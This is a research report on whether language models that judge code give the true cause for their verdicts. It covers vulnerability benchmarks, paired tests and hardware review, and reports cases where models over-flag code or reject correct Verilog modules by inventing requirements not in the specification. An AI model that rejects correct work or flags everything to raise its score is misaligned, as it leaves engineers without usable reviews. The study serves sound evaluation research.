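# Are language models right about code for the right reasons? Measuring explanations against the true cause

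## Verdicts, explanations and what makes a reason right

Developers ask language models whether a function contains a security hole, whether a proposed change introduces a bug, or what a program will print. The answer usually has two parts. The verdict classifies the code, for example as vulnerable or safe, and the explanation is the reason the model gives for the verdict. Most benchmarks score only the verdict. Some researchers now score the explanation too, because a model can correctly classify code as faulty but give the wrong reason, and whoever repairs the code relies on that reason.

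Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, give an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model correctly called get_conn_text vulnerable. This is a C function in the caching program memcached that turns the address of a network connection into readable text. But the model attributed the vulnerability to a call to sprintf and described a nearby call to strncpy, the actual cause, as good practice. A developer who followed this advice would rewrite the harmless sprintf call and leave the bug in place.

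The mistake is understandable. Both calls write text into a buffer, a block of memory of fixed size. Programmers often recommend strncpy because it limits the number of characters copied, which normally keeps the copy from overflowing its destination. In memcached, the programmers based the limit on the size of the destination buffer, so it protected only the destination. The source, a field holding a file path, can be shorter. A developer's comment in openSUSE's *File memcached-CVE-2019-15026.patch of Package memcached* explains that optimised versions of strncpy may then read past the end of the source while looking for the character that ends the string. The fix bases the limit on the size of the source.

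The sprintf call's output fits its buffer in the copy of memcached's source that CentOS hosts, although the call looks worse because sprintf accepts no limit on how much it writes. The calling function reserves twelve bytes more than the longest permitted path, which is enough for the protocol name, the colons and the port number.

### Records of a fault, and scores for a verdict

The function and its faulty call match CVE-2019-15026. A CVE is the public identifier of a known vulnerability. The entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2019-15026 Detail*, has the usual one-sentence description, severity score, links to further documents and category. The description mentions an over-read in conn_to_str, the function that calls get_conn_text in the CentOS copy. It does not mention strncpy, so a reader has to follow the link to the fix commit to find that. A fix commit is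 the recorded change to a project's code that removes the fault, so comparing the lines before and after it indicates where the developers located the problem.

The category comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a hierarchical catalogue of kinds of software weakness. Unlike a CVE number, which identifies one fault in one program, a CWE number identifies a kind of fault that may occur in many programs. NVD files the memcached fault under CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. An overflow through sprintf would have been an out-of-bounds write, CWE-787, so checking the category alone would have been enough here to show that the explanation was wrong.

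Researchers use various names for the documented true fault with which they compare an explanation; this report uses "reference cause" for all of them. It has to be a cause and not a consequence, because a grader who marked explanations on their account of the damage may have no agreed answer to mark against. For example, the records of one memcached vulnerability all describe a read beyond the end of a buffer, but they disagree about the harm. NVD's severity score is based on a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality. Red Hat's entry, which Arunesh (2019) opened as *Bug 1753862 (CVE-2019-15026)*, lists a low impact on confidentiality, because an attacker might see fragments of the program's memory. The developer who wrote the patch was unsure whether the over-read "can cause any actual problem".

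Many of the explanations in this field are chains of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps on its way to an answer. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, obtained some of theirs by asking the model to think step by step. In other prompts they told it to work as human security experts do, by first getting an overview of the code, then picking out the parts that could be dangerous and examining those in detail before answering. A model can also write its explanation after giving its verdict. Either way, the explanation is normally free prose, and Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, argue that fluent prose makes logical leaps and contradictions easy to miss.

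Verdicts are simpler to score. Suppose that a model judges 100 vulnerable functions and 100 safe ones, with these invented results:

| | Verdict "vulnerable" | Verdict "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Safe code | 20 false positives | 80 true negatives |

Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model catches, here 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 67% here. It stays low if either precision or recall is low.

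None of these figures depends on the explanation. Claude's answer on get_conn_text is a lucky hit, meaning a correct "vulnerable" verdict whose explanation names the wrong cause, but it goes into the top left cell with any answer that found the strncpy fault. To separate the two kinds of answer, Lu and colleagues redefine the task so that the model must produce a pair (Y, R), where Y is the verdict and R the reasoning. The model succeeds only if Y is correct and R matches the documented root cause. By that standard, 30.3% of the correct verdicts in their experiments rested on incorrect reasoning, though published figures for the gap between correct verdicts and correct reasoning vary a great deal.

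### Four properties of an explanation

"The right reason" can mean at least four things. The explanation may name the true cause. Its claims may be grounded, meaning that the code given to the model supports them. It may agree with the model's own verdict. Or it may be faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the verdict. Researchers do not distinguish these meanings consistently. For example, when Lu and colleagues write that models "largely remain faithful to the original code context", they mean that the models seldom invent variables or function calls, which is grounding.

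An explanation can agree with a correct verdict, and even identify the correct kind of fault, but still be ungrounded. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that manages a cache. Its function evict_entry looks up an entry, calls cache_remove, and lowers a counter of how many parts of the program still use the entry. When the counter reaches zero, the function frees the entry's memory and then passes the entry's name to a log. That last step reads memory the program has already freed, which is a use-after-free (CWE-416). A language model reported a use-after-free, but its explanation said that cache_remove had freed the entry and that the illegal access happened on the next line, which touches the counter. In fact, cache_remove only deletes a key from an index. The model had relied on an outdated comment in the code.

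Hu and colleagues use what the code does as their standard. That seems right for a question about what a program will do with memory, though one could object that the comment was part of the model's input and so gave the claim some support.

Another of their cases shows the reverse combination, in which the cause may well be the true one but nobody can find the claims in the code. Anthropic's Sonnet-5 flagged kvm_ioctl_create_device, a function in the Linux kernel, and cited CVE-2019-6974 in support. Hu and colleagues count the citation as wrong because this CVE concerns a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free. That objection looks weak, since faulty reference counting is a common cause of use-after-free. A program that miscounts the users of a piece of memory may free it while one of them still holds a pointer to it. The citation may therefore identify the right fault. It is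 still ungrounded, because a CVE number is outside knowledge that no reader could check against the function's text, and because the model also flagged the corrected version of the function.

Naming the true cause does not guarantee that the rest of an explanation is sound, either. Lu and colleagues compare the root cause in the explanation with the documented one, so an explanation can pass despite a false step in its reasoning.

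Agreement with the verdict is the weakest of the four properties. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives an example in CVE-2021-3640, a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "SAFE" in three separate runs, as did two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, in three runs each. They gave essentially the same justification each time, that the function releases a lock, so the pointer it uses must be valid. In fact, an earlier call can invalidate the object behind the pointer while the function still holds the lock. The explanation agrees with the verdict, but both are false. The nine matching answers are also weak corroboration, because both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro too.

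A verdict that disagrees with the label can also hide good analysis. Hu and colleagues describe models that identify a vulnerability step by step and then conclude that the code is safe. Lu and colleagues checked a sample of 400 answers by hand and found a related problem in 14 of them. In these, the model labelled patched code vulnerable, but its reasoning was sound. For instance, it analysed the patch accurately or raised a different concern. Scoring only the verdicts would count all 14 as false positives.

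### Faithfulness and the history of the phrase

Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires evidence about the model as well as the code. The idea is older than language models that review code. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), an early use of the phrase in machine learning, studied image, text and tabular classifiers. It called a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. The paper cited a hospital model which had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. The pattern was real, but it arose because these patients had received better care, and a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have put them in danger. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*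 (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to state which quality of an explanation they were evaluating. It distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. It also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a strict yes-or-no definition may be impossible for any method to meet.

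In one experiment, Ross and colleagues produced faithful explanations that exposed a wrong reason. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit during training but was random in the test. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, whereas a network trained on the unaltered images reached 96% in the test. The explanations were gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel influences the output. They correctly showed that the network relied on the grey square, which is not a valid reason for calling a digit a 7.

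A language model could fail in the opposite way. It might answer "vulnerable" because it recognises a well-known function's name, then repeat the cause given in a published advisory. The explanation would be true of the code but unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Ullah and colleagues found that changing only the names of functions or variables could lead even GPT-4 and PaLM2, the strongest models they tested in 2023, to wrong answers in 26% of cases. Those models are long out of date, but any model trained on the advisories could still fail this way.

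When Ross and colleagues used the phrase "right for the right reasons" in 2017, they computed their explanations from the network itself, which tied the explanations to its behaviour by construction. A language model's explanation of its verdict on code is more text from the same model and has no such tie. A match with the reference cause shows that the model can state the cause, but not whether the cause had anything to do with the verdict. To be right for the right reasons in the 2017 sense, the explanation would have to both give the true cause and faithfully reflect how the model reached its verdict.

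A correct explanation doesn't show how the model arrived at it, and how much that matters depends on the use. A developer with one function to repair needs only the true cause. A company deciding whether to trust the model with future code also needs to know how the model found the cause, because a model that recognised well-known functions by name will do worse on code that nobody has written about.

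### Which methods measure which property

| Property | What the explanation is compared with | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Names the true cause | The reference cause or, more coarsely, a category label such as a CWE number | Grading by people or by another language model; matching of labels |
| Grounded | The code supplied to the model | Checks of each claim or step against the code |
| Agrees with the verdict | The model's own verdict | Searches for contradictions |
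| Faithful | Whatever produced the verdict | Edits to the code, followed by a second query |

The check in the first row requires that somebody already knows the true cause. Hu and colleagues, who call the next two checks "code adherence" and "internal consistency", stress that neither needs a reference cause, so an analyst can apply both to new code that no CVE describes. But these two checks cannot establish that an explanation has found the fault. A model could make only true statements about a function, draw a conclusion that fits them, and never mention the faulty line.

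Grading only the bug's category can also miss a wrong explanation. The cache explanation relies on a nonexistent call that frees the entry, yet it would get full marks if graded only on the CWE number, because use-after-free was the right category.

Editing the code can show that an explanation is unfaithful. If renaming a variable reverses the verdict and the explanation never mentioned the name, the explanation left out something that mattered. A verdict that stays the same is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful. In paired tests, the model judges both the faulty version of a function and the corrected one, and doesn't need to explain its verdicts. These tests don't measure any of the four properties directly, but they show whether the verdict changes when the fault is fixed.

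## How a model can score well without finding the fault

The invented model in the previous section reached an F1 of about 67% on its 200 functions. A program that prints "vulnerable" for every function, without reading any of them, reaches the same F1.

To see why, take a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, and a model that flags a share f of them at random. Its recall is f, because it flags that share of the vulnerable functions. It flags the same share of the safe functions, so half of its alarms are correct and its precision is 0.5. It is right about a share f of the vulnerable half and 1 − f of the safe half, which gives an accuracy of 0.5 whatever f is. But F1 depends on f:

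F1 = 2 × 0.5 × f / (0.5 + f) = f / (f + 0.5)

If half the code is vulnerable, a model that cannot tell vulnerable code from safe code gets an F1 of 0.29 by flagging a fifth of the code, 0.5 by flagging half and about 0.67 by flagging everything. Over-flagging, meaning calling much code faulty whether or not it is, therefore raises F1 even for such a model.

The effect is large in practice. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on six benchmarks that pair each vulnerable function with its corrected version. Across the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86), but hardly at all with how often it classified both correctly (0.16, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero).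 GPT-5.2 had or tied for the highest F1 on five of the six benchmarks. On the largest, it flagged 88% of all functions, and its F1 of 0.67 was about what it would have got by flagging every one.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags and the share of safe functions that it clears, so random flagging scores 50% regardless of how many functions are flagged. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used this metric to test 14 models that were current in March 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo. The models scored between 50% and 55%.

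Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness when most of the code is safe, because a model can score well by calling everything safe. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built the PrimeVul dataset, whose test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones. Calling all of them safe would give an accuracy of 97.3%. StarCoder2, an open code model that they had trained on an older dataset, reached an accuracy of 97.1% on this test set but an F1 of 3%.

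### Testing both versions of a function

Ding and colleagues also proposed scoring the two verdicts of a paired test together, and they kept only pairs whose versions share at least 80% of their text. The model judges each version separately, which gives four possible outcomes. For a model that flags a share f of all code at random, the chance of each outcome is a simple product:

| Outcome | Faulty version | Corrected version | Chance | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
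|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | flagged | cleared | f(1 − f) | 25% | 9% |
| Both called faulty | flagged | flagged | f² | 25% | 81% |
| Both called safe | cleared | cleared | (1 − f)² | 25% | 1% |
| Labels reversed | cleared | flagged | (1 − f)f | 25% | 9% |

If a model flags a share f of the code, its chance of getting both members of a pair right is 1/4 − (f − 1/2)², which peaks at 25% when f is 0.5. Raising f to 0.9 lifts F1 from 0.50 to 0.64 but cuts the share of pairs the model gets right from 25% to 9%, and flagging everything reduces that share to zero.

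Random flagging also produces as many reversed pairs as correct ones on average. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones to get a net score, which averages zero for random flagging, whatever the flagging rate. Using the net score can change a ranking. On their largest benchmark, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, got 20.7% of pairs right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7%. But Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of pairs and Opus only 1.9%, so Opus had the higher net score, at 15.8 points compared with 9.5 for Qwen3-8B.

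The net score always equals recall minus the false positive rate, which is the share of safe functions that the model flags. Pairs in which the model flags both versions add equally to both rates and cancel out. One can therefore compute the score without knowing which functions are paired. Knowing the pairs also lets one count how often the model gives both versions the same verdict.

In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting showed a slight ability to tell apart the two versions in each PrimeVul pair, getting 12.9% of the pairs right and 8.3% the wrong way round. They concluded that it could not outperform random guessing, which got 22.7% right, but that is too harsh. Random guessing gives different answers to the two versions half of the time, so it gets many pairs right and equally many the wrong way round. A model will usually give the same answer to two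 nearly identical texts, so it gets fewer pairs right even if it has some skill.

Models that see only the function have made modest progress on these pairs since 2024. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on a sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs, and each got between 7% and 18% right. They did not test the successors of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. They also cite one much higher result, 64%, from a system of several cooperating agents that first writes down how the code should behave.

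### Why two verdicts on similar code tend to agree

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, published enough detail to show how much this agreement matters. They collected 100 pairs of Python functions with vulnerabilities disclosed between 2021 and 2025, and first gave three models each function alone. The "expected" column below is recall × (1 − false positive rate), the number of pairs a model would get right if its verdicts on the two versions were independent. The other figures are from Sun and Meng.

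| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Both right | Expected | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 32% | 19 | 26.5 | 20 | 49 | 12 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54% | 43% | 26 | 30.8 | 28 | 31 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 25% | 21 | 31.5 | 21 | 54 | 4 |

All three models fall short of the expected figure in the "both right" column. GPT-5.2 flagged 42 vulnerable functions and 25 corrected ones. If the two sets of flags had been independent, it would have flagged both versions in about 10.5 pairs (0.42 × 0.25 × 100). It flagged both in 21, so it got both versions right in about 10.5 fewer pairs than expected. It still flagged half of the 42 vulnerable functions after they were corrected.

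Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same pattern on a larger scale. They added 61 open models to their original seven, and for 64 of the 68 the two verdicts agreed more often than they would if they were independent. For 37 of the 68, they could not distinguish the net score from zero. They also summarise *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), where every model averaged between 49% and 54% over the two halves of the pairs because each tended to give the same answer for both. *Calibration Without Comprehension* includes an extreme case, an older detector called DeepWukong that predicted "safe" for every sample.

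One likely reason is that models misread the code that a fix adds. Many fixes insert a check that an index is within bounds or that a pointer is not NULL, meaning that it points to something. Steenhoek and colleagues read 300 answers by hand and found that half of the explanations involving such checks got them wrong. A model that overlooks the new check may give the fixed code the same verdict as the original.

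A model that falls short of the expected figure is not necessarily worse than its rivals. GPT-5.2 has the largest shortfall in the table, yet when it gave the two versions different verdicts, it had them the right way round in 21 of 25 pairs. GLM-4.7 got more pairs right, but it had the verdicts the right way round in only 26 of the 41 pairs where they differed. Reporting only the first outcome hides this difference.

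Some pairs are also hard to tell apart by reading only the function. In CVE-2021-43781, one of Sun and Meng's examples, a function called publish checks whether the user may publish before it publishes a draft. But the call to the check doesn't specify which draft, and the program's default policy, defined elsewhere, lets any user pass the check. The fix adds the draft as an argument to the check. To see why that matters, a reviewer has to look at the policy and at how neighbouring functions call the same check.

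DREA is Sun and Meng's system for this kind of search. One model forms hypotheses about possible vulnerabilities, and a second, smaller model searches the project's files for evidence. With DREA, the number of pairs judged correctly rose from 19 to 42 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 26 to 34 for GLM-4.7 and from 21 to 30 for GPT-5.2. Part of the change for DeepSeek-V3.2 was that it flagged code more often, since the number of pairs in which it flagged both versions also rose, from 20 to 38.

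Another comparison in the same experiment shows that F1 can rise while the pair score falls. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received the whole source file, it had an F1 of 57.6% and got 26 pairs right. When it searched the project without the second model, its F1 rose to 61.6%, but it got only 24 pairs right. Its recall rose by 16 points and its false positive rate by 23 points.

These false positive rates may be somewhat too high. Sun and Meng call a corrected function safe only with respect to the documented vulnerability, so they count an alarm about any other fault as false, even if that fault is real.

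### Reviewers that reject correct hardware code

Paired tests also exist outside security. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests whether models can review register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the circuits of a chip. Each of its 114 pairs contains two Verilog modules written to the same specification, one that passes its simulation tests and one that fails them. In 97 pairs, the fault is a mistake a language model made while trying to write the code, and in the other 17, an engineer inserted it by hand. The reviewing model sees the specification and one module, and answers "correct" or "buggy" or abstains.

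Twelve models took the test. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

All of the 12 models except Llama 3.3 70B missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. The share of correct modules that a model rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs, which would make it look like one of the best reviewers on recall alone. It also rejected most of the correct modules, so an engineer would learn little from its "buggy" verdicts. Mahmud audited the explanations and found that some of the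 correct "buggy" verdicts were based on defects that do not exist.

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. Models misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those that determine how many bits an expression has. They added requirements that were not in the specification, such as a particular style of reset. They also rejected legal constructs from SystemVerilog, a newer form of Verilog.

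The best pair scores here are far above those for vulnerabilities, probably mainly because the model has a specification to compare the code with and the modules are short, at most 134 lines. Mahmud's results on artificial bugs are evidence against another explanation, that models recognize the faulty modules by their style because a language model wrote most of them. For 42 of the designs, the benchmark also has a version of the correct module with a single small change, such as a swapped operator, so the style stays the same. The models missed only 9 of 504 such bugs, compared with 28 of 504 real ones. A benchmark made only of artificial bugs would therefore underestimate how many real bugs a reviewer misses.

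*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compared five models on three benchmarks and also found that they often rejected correct implementations. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair, false rejections could rise sharply while false acceptances fell. A study that asks models for explanations can therefore change how much code they flag.

Not all models over-flag, however. When shown only the function, all three models in Sun and Meng's test called both versions safe more often than they called both vulnerable. Flag rates among Cichoń and Dmitruk's 68 models ranged from 3% to 100%.

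### Right verdicts from shortcuts

If a model got every pair right, its verdicts would depend on something that the fixes changed, but the score would not show what. For example, a function might use an array index without checking its bounds. The developer adds the missing check and, in the same edit, a harmless NULL check. A model that blames the missing NULL check will flag the old version and clear the new one, so it gets the pair right while naming the wrong cause. Sun and Meng also argue that pair scores cannot separate lucky hits from real understanding. For this reason, some researchers now grade the explanations within paired tests.

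A model can also exploit a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the test data but isn't the fault. Length can be such a shortcut, since fixes usually add code. The corrected version was the longer one in 87.5% of the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk examined. The usual test offers some protection because it shows the model one version at a time, so the model can't compare their lengths. *TREAT* (2025) shows the model both versions together and has it label each. If the lengths there are similarly lopsided, a model would score very well by calling the shorter version vulnerable. Showing two candidates together can also make their order matter. When Mahmud asked models to choose the correct one of two modules, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of the 114 pairs after the modules swapped places.

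Cichoń and Dmitruk also looked for such features inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to tell which version of a function was vulnerable. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probe was right 78% of the time for the median model, so it was using more than length. On 125 pairs in which the fix had removed code, it was right only 55% of the time, apparently because it had learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add. The models' own verdicts did not make use of what the probe could extract from the activations. In the six models that Cichoń and Dmitruk compared directly, the verdicts ranked the two versions correctly only 50% to 57% of the time.

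Classifiers trained on vulnerability datasets have more shortcuts available. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurred in a function. It had no information about word order, so it could not follow what the code does. On BigVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions, it reached an F1 of 86%, compared with 96% for the best published method. On Devign, another popular dataset, it reached 62%, against 68%, but on DiverseVul it reached only 11%, against 48%.

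These results show that a model can score well on two of the datasets without understanding the code. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove that the published methods got their scores this way. The results also apply most directly to models trained on the same dataset. A general language model that is only prompted has not learned BigVul's word frequencies from labelled examples, though it may have seen the functions and their fixes in its training data. Cichoń and Dmitruk could not rule this out for their own tests, because most of the benchmarks were public before any of the models came out.

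A model can also classify a function correctly from memory if the training set contains a copy of it. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set. In CVEfixes, another collection, the share was 18.9%.

Scores fell sharply when Ding and colleagues removed duplicates, labelled functions more strictly and tested only on code newer than the training code. StarCoder2 trained on BigVul had an F1 of 68% on that dataset but 3% on PrimeVul. Part of that drop came from the change of dataset, because F1 rose to 18% when they both trained and tested the model on PrimeVul. Even then, it got only 2.3% of pairs right and classified both versions as safe in 88%.

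### Right verdicts on wrong labels

Researchers usually label functions automatically by finding a commit that fixes a vulnerability and marking the old version of every function it changed as vulnerable. These labels are often wrong. If a developer fixes an overflow by passing a buffer's size to a function, every function that calls it has to change too, and is therefore labeled vulnerable. Other functions get the label because the commit also tidied their spacing or comments, or because the commit did not fix a vulnerability.

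Risse and colleagues had two security researchers check 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three datasets. The label was right for 39 in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, which includes figures from an earlier study, between 24% and 60% of these labels were right in six of seven older datasets. The seventh, SVEN, is a small dataset labelled by hand, and 94% of its labels were right. PrimeVul uses two stricter automatic rules. The first accepts a function only if the commit changed no other function, and 86% of its labels were right. The second requires the vulnerability's NVD description to name the function, or to name its file when the commit changed no other function there, and 92% of its labels were right.

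The exact percentage of correct labels is uncertain. Ding and colleagues found that 24% of the "vulnerable" labels in Devign were correct, while Risse and colleagues found 47%. The two researchers in Risse's study initially agreed on only 82% of the functions. But both studies found that more than half of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul and Devign were wrong.

Such labels distort the scores in favour of models that over-flag. If 39% of the functions labelled "vulnerable" really are vulnerable, a perfect detector that flags only those has a measured recall of 39%, while a program that flags everything has 100%. For the other 61%, a "vulnerable" verdict is scored as correct even though the function doesn't have the kind of fault recorded, so no explanation could name the true cause.

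Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Mahmud's final set of 114 pairs leaves out six in which the "buggy" module worked the same as the correct one and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs had accounted for 59 of the models' 118 apparent misses. Most models had also seemed to share a weakness on one group of faulty modules, missing 30% to 50% of them, but three of the six pairs caused that whole effect.

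Even a correct label may be impossible to justify from the function alone. Risse and colleagues checked 300 functions and found that 151 were truly vulnerable. To confirm each vulnerability, they needed information from outside the function, usually what another function does or what values the callers pass in. For 82 of 90 functions labeled "safe", they could also invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

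A verdict on a single function can still be better than a blind guess, because some kinds of surrounding code are much more likely than others. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* includes an example from a machine-learning library, a function that divides by a number from its caller and crashes if that number is zero. A careful reader could say that the function is vulnerable if a caller can pass zero. That answer identifies the right cause and goes as far as the code supports, but a test that accepts only "vulnerable" or "safe" cannot record the condition.

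## Establishing the true cause with which explanations are compared

To credit an answer such as "vulnerable if a caller can pass zero", a grader needs a written account of what was wrong with the function. Researchers seldom find one ready-made, and every kind of material they use in its place is incomplete. Most assemble the account from the CVE description, the fix commit, the developers' discussions or an expert's own diagnosis. Others start from code with a deliberately planted fault, or from code that fails a test.

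### What each record leaves out

The CVE description is the easiest to obtain, and most benchmarks rely on it. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another version of the paper with the memcached example, argues that these descriptions are too short to judge an explanation by. In the memcached example, the description named a function but not the faulty call.

The fix commit shows which lines the developers changed, but it may not show why the old lines were dangerous. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of CVE-2021-46666, a vulnerability in the database MariaDB. The diff, the line-by-line record of the change, shows only that a function called const_item used to always return "true" and now does so only if the expression uses no tables. MariaDB crashed because its query optimiser relied on this value when it moved conditions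 from one part of a query to another, and so treated some non-constant expressions as constant. A grader who had only the diff would struggle to tell a correct account of the crash from an invented one.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mono*, call a fix undecidable if the code before it gave almost no sign of the vulnerability. In CVE-2022-20500, a Java method passed an error to its caller, which is normal in Java but here could make the whole system restart repeatedly. In CVE-2019-14837, a program gave its service accounts a placeholder email address, which broke an unwritten rule. Gao and colleagues estimate that about 16.7% of the CVEs in MegaVul, a large vulnerability dataset, have undecidable fixes. The estimate comes from a system of language models that searches each project for the cause and sets aside cases where it finds none, so a stronger system might produce a lower figure.

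Datasets can also omit part of a fix. For CVE-2017-15116, the developers moved some code to a new interface, but the CleanVul dataset kept only the part of the commit that empties one function. The entry therefore looks like a code cleanup instead of a security fix.

Even a complete fix does not always show the one place where the fault lies. Risse and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter of the vulnerabilities were fixed in a different function from the one where they take effect, for example where the code writes past the end of a buffer. Sometimes developers could also have repaired the fault in either of two places, by adding a check to a function or to the code that calls it. In those cases, Risse and colleagues counted only the called function as vulnerable. This rule is sensible, but it is a convention, and an explanation that blames the caller for passing an unchecked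 value could be just as useful to a developer.

The developers' discussions can supply the missing reason, as the comment about strncpy did for memcached. But for some vulnerabilities, the discussion is too limited to establish the cause, or it conflicts with the other records.

An expert can study all of this and write a diagnosis, but that takes time. Two researchers needed more than 150 hours to check 300 functions for Risse and colleagues, even though they wrote only short justifications and allowed themselves only 15 minutes to decide on a function before discussing it or giving up.

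Whoever plants a fault knows its cause, so nobody has to investigate it. The Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small C and C++ programs with known weaknesses, has comments that mark the flaw. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues combined those comments with the faulty lines to get a reference cause, then removed the comments before showing the code to a model. But planted faults are simpler than real ones, and models miss them less often, as the hardware tests showed.

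A failing test proves that a program gives a wrong output, but somebody still has to work out which line is responsible. For the hardware benchmark RTLReviewBench, Mahmud gave the graders the specification, the faulty module, a correct module and the simulator's report of where the two modules' outputs differed. The graders had to find the defect themselves before they could judge whether an explanation named it.

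### From 5,078 CVEs to 114 test cases

Lu and colleagues combined several of these records. They first merged three existing datasets, PrimeVul, ReposVul and R2Vul. They removed test files, documentation, duplicates and samples longer than 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which left 5,078 CVEs of 149 CWE types. Then they downloaded the 805 projects involved and extracted, for each function, the functions it calls, up to three layers of functions that call it, the definitions of its data types and the global variables it uses.

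Next they followed each fix commit to the pull request where developers had proposed and discussed the change, and to any linked bug reports. GPT-5 merged the CVE description, category, diff, commit message and discussions, including any screenshots, into a report. The report's central field, the root cause, had to connect the condition that triggers the vulnerability with the operation that goes wrong. GPT-5 also had to indicate whether the evidence was sufficient or still conflicted.

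GPT-5 marked 94 cases as unresolved. Two of the paper's authors examined these independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. They established the cause in 14 cases and dropped the other 80 for lack of evidence, which left 4,998 reference causes.

This procedure leaves 4,984 diagnoses that GPT-5 had declared resolved on its own. To check them, two authors took a random sample of 100 and worked out the causes from the code, patches, bug reports and discussions, without seeing what GPT-5 had written. They found the same cause as GPT-5 in all 100 cases.

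That is a strong result, but if 3% of GPT-5's diagnoses were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The check is therefore compatible with up to about 150 errors among the 4,984. The authors also worked from the same kinds of records as GPT-5, so a bug that the original developers misunderstood could have misled both.

Lu and colleagues used only 114 of the 4,998 CVEs to evaluate models. They wanted every reference cause in the test to have been verified by people, which was true only of the 100 in the sample and the 14 settled by hand. They also wanted to limit the cost. Testing ten models with two prompts on both the vulnerable and the corrected version of each function required 4,560 answers for 114 CVEs, and would have required almost 200,000 for all 4,998. They used much of the remaining material to train a model.

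The selection slightly changes what the test measures. The 14 contested cases are 12% of the test set but only 0.3% of the full collection, so hard-to-diagnose vulnerabilities are over-represented. However, the 80 cases that the human reviewers could not resolve are missing.

### Leaving the diagnosis to the grader

Sun and Meng used a shorter procedure to build RepoPairBench, the 100 Python pairs on which they tested DREA. They collected fix commits linked to CVEs in NVD and extracted the changed functions. They kept a pair only if the old and new versions of the function lined up cleanly, the fix changed a single function, the commit neither added nor deleted any files or functions, and they could restore the whole project as it stood just before and just after the fix. They verified each pair by hand. The pairs cover 48 CWE categories.

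The grader, a language model, has to infer the cause of each vulnerability from the CVE description, commit message, diff and category labels while it judges the explanation, because nobody wrote the cause out. This takes less work than writing out each cause, and it avoids the risk of a summary distorting the evidence. But when a commit is as uninformative as MariaDB's, the grader may infer the wrong cause and reject a correct explanation. Lu and colleagues' grader only has to compare two statements of a cause.

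### Six bugs that were not bugs

A test can also fail when there is no fault to explain. In the six pairs that Mahmud left out of RTLReviewBench, the "buggy" modules had failed the simulation tests only narrowly, and a closer look showed that the failures were not caused by a fault.

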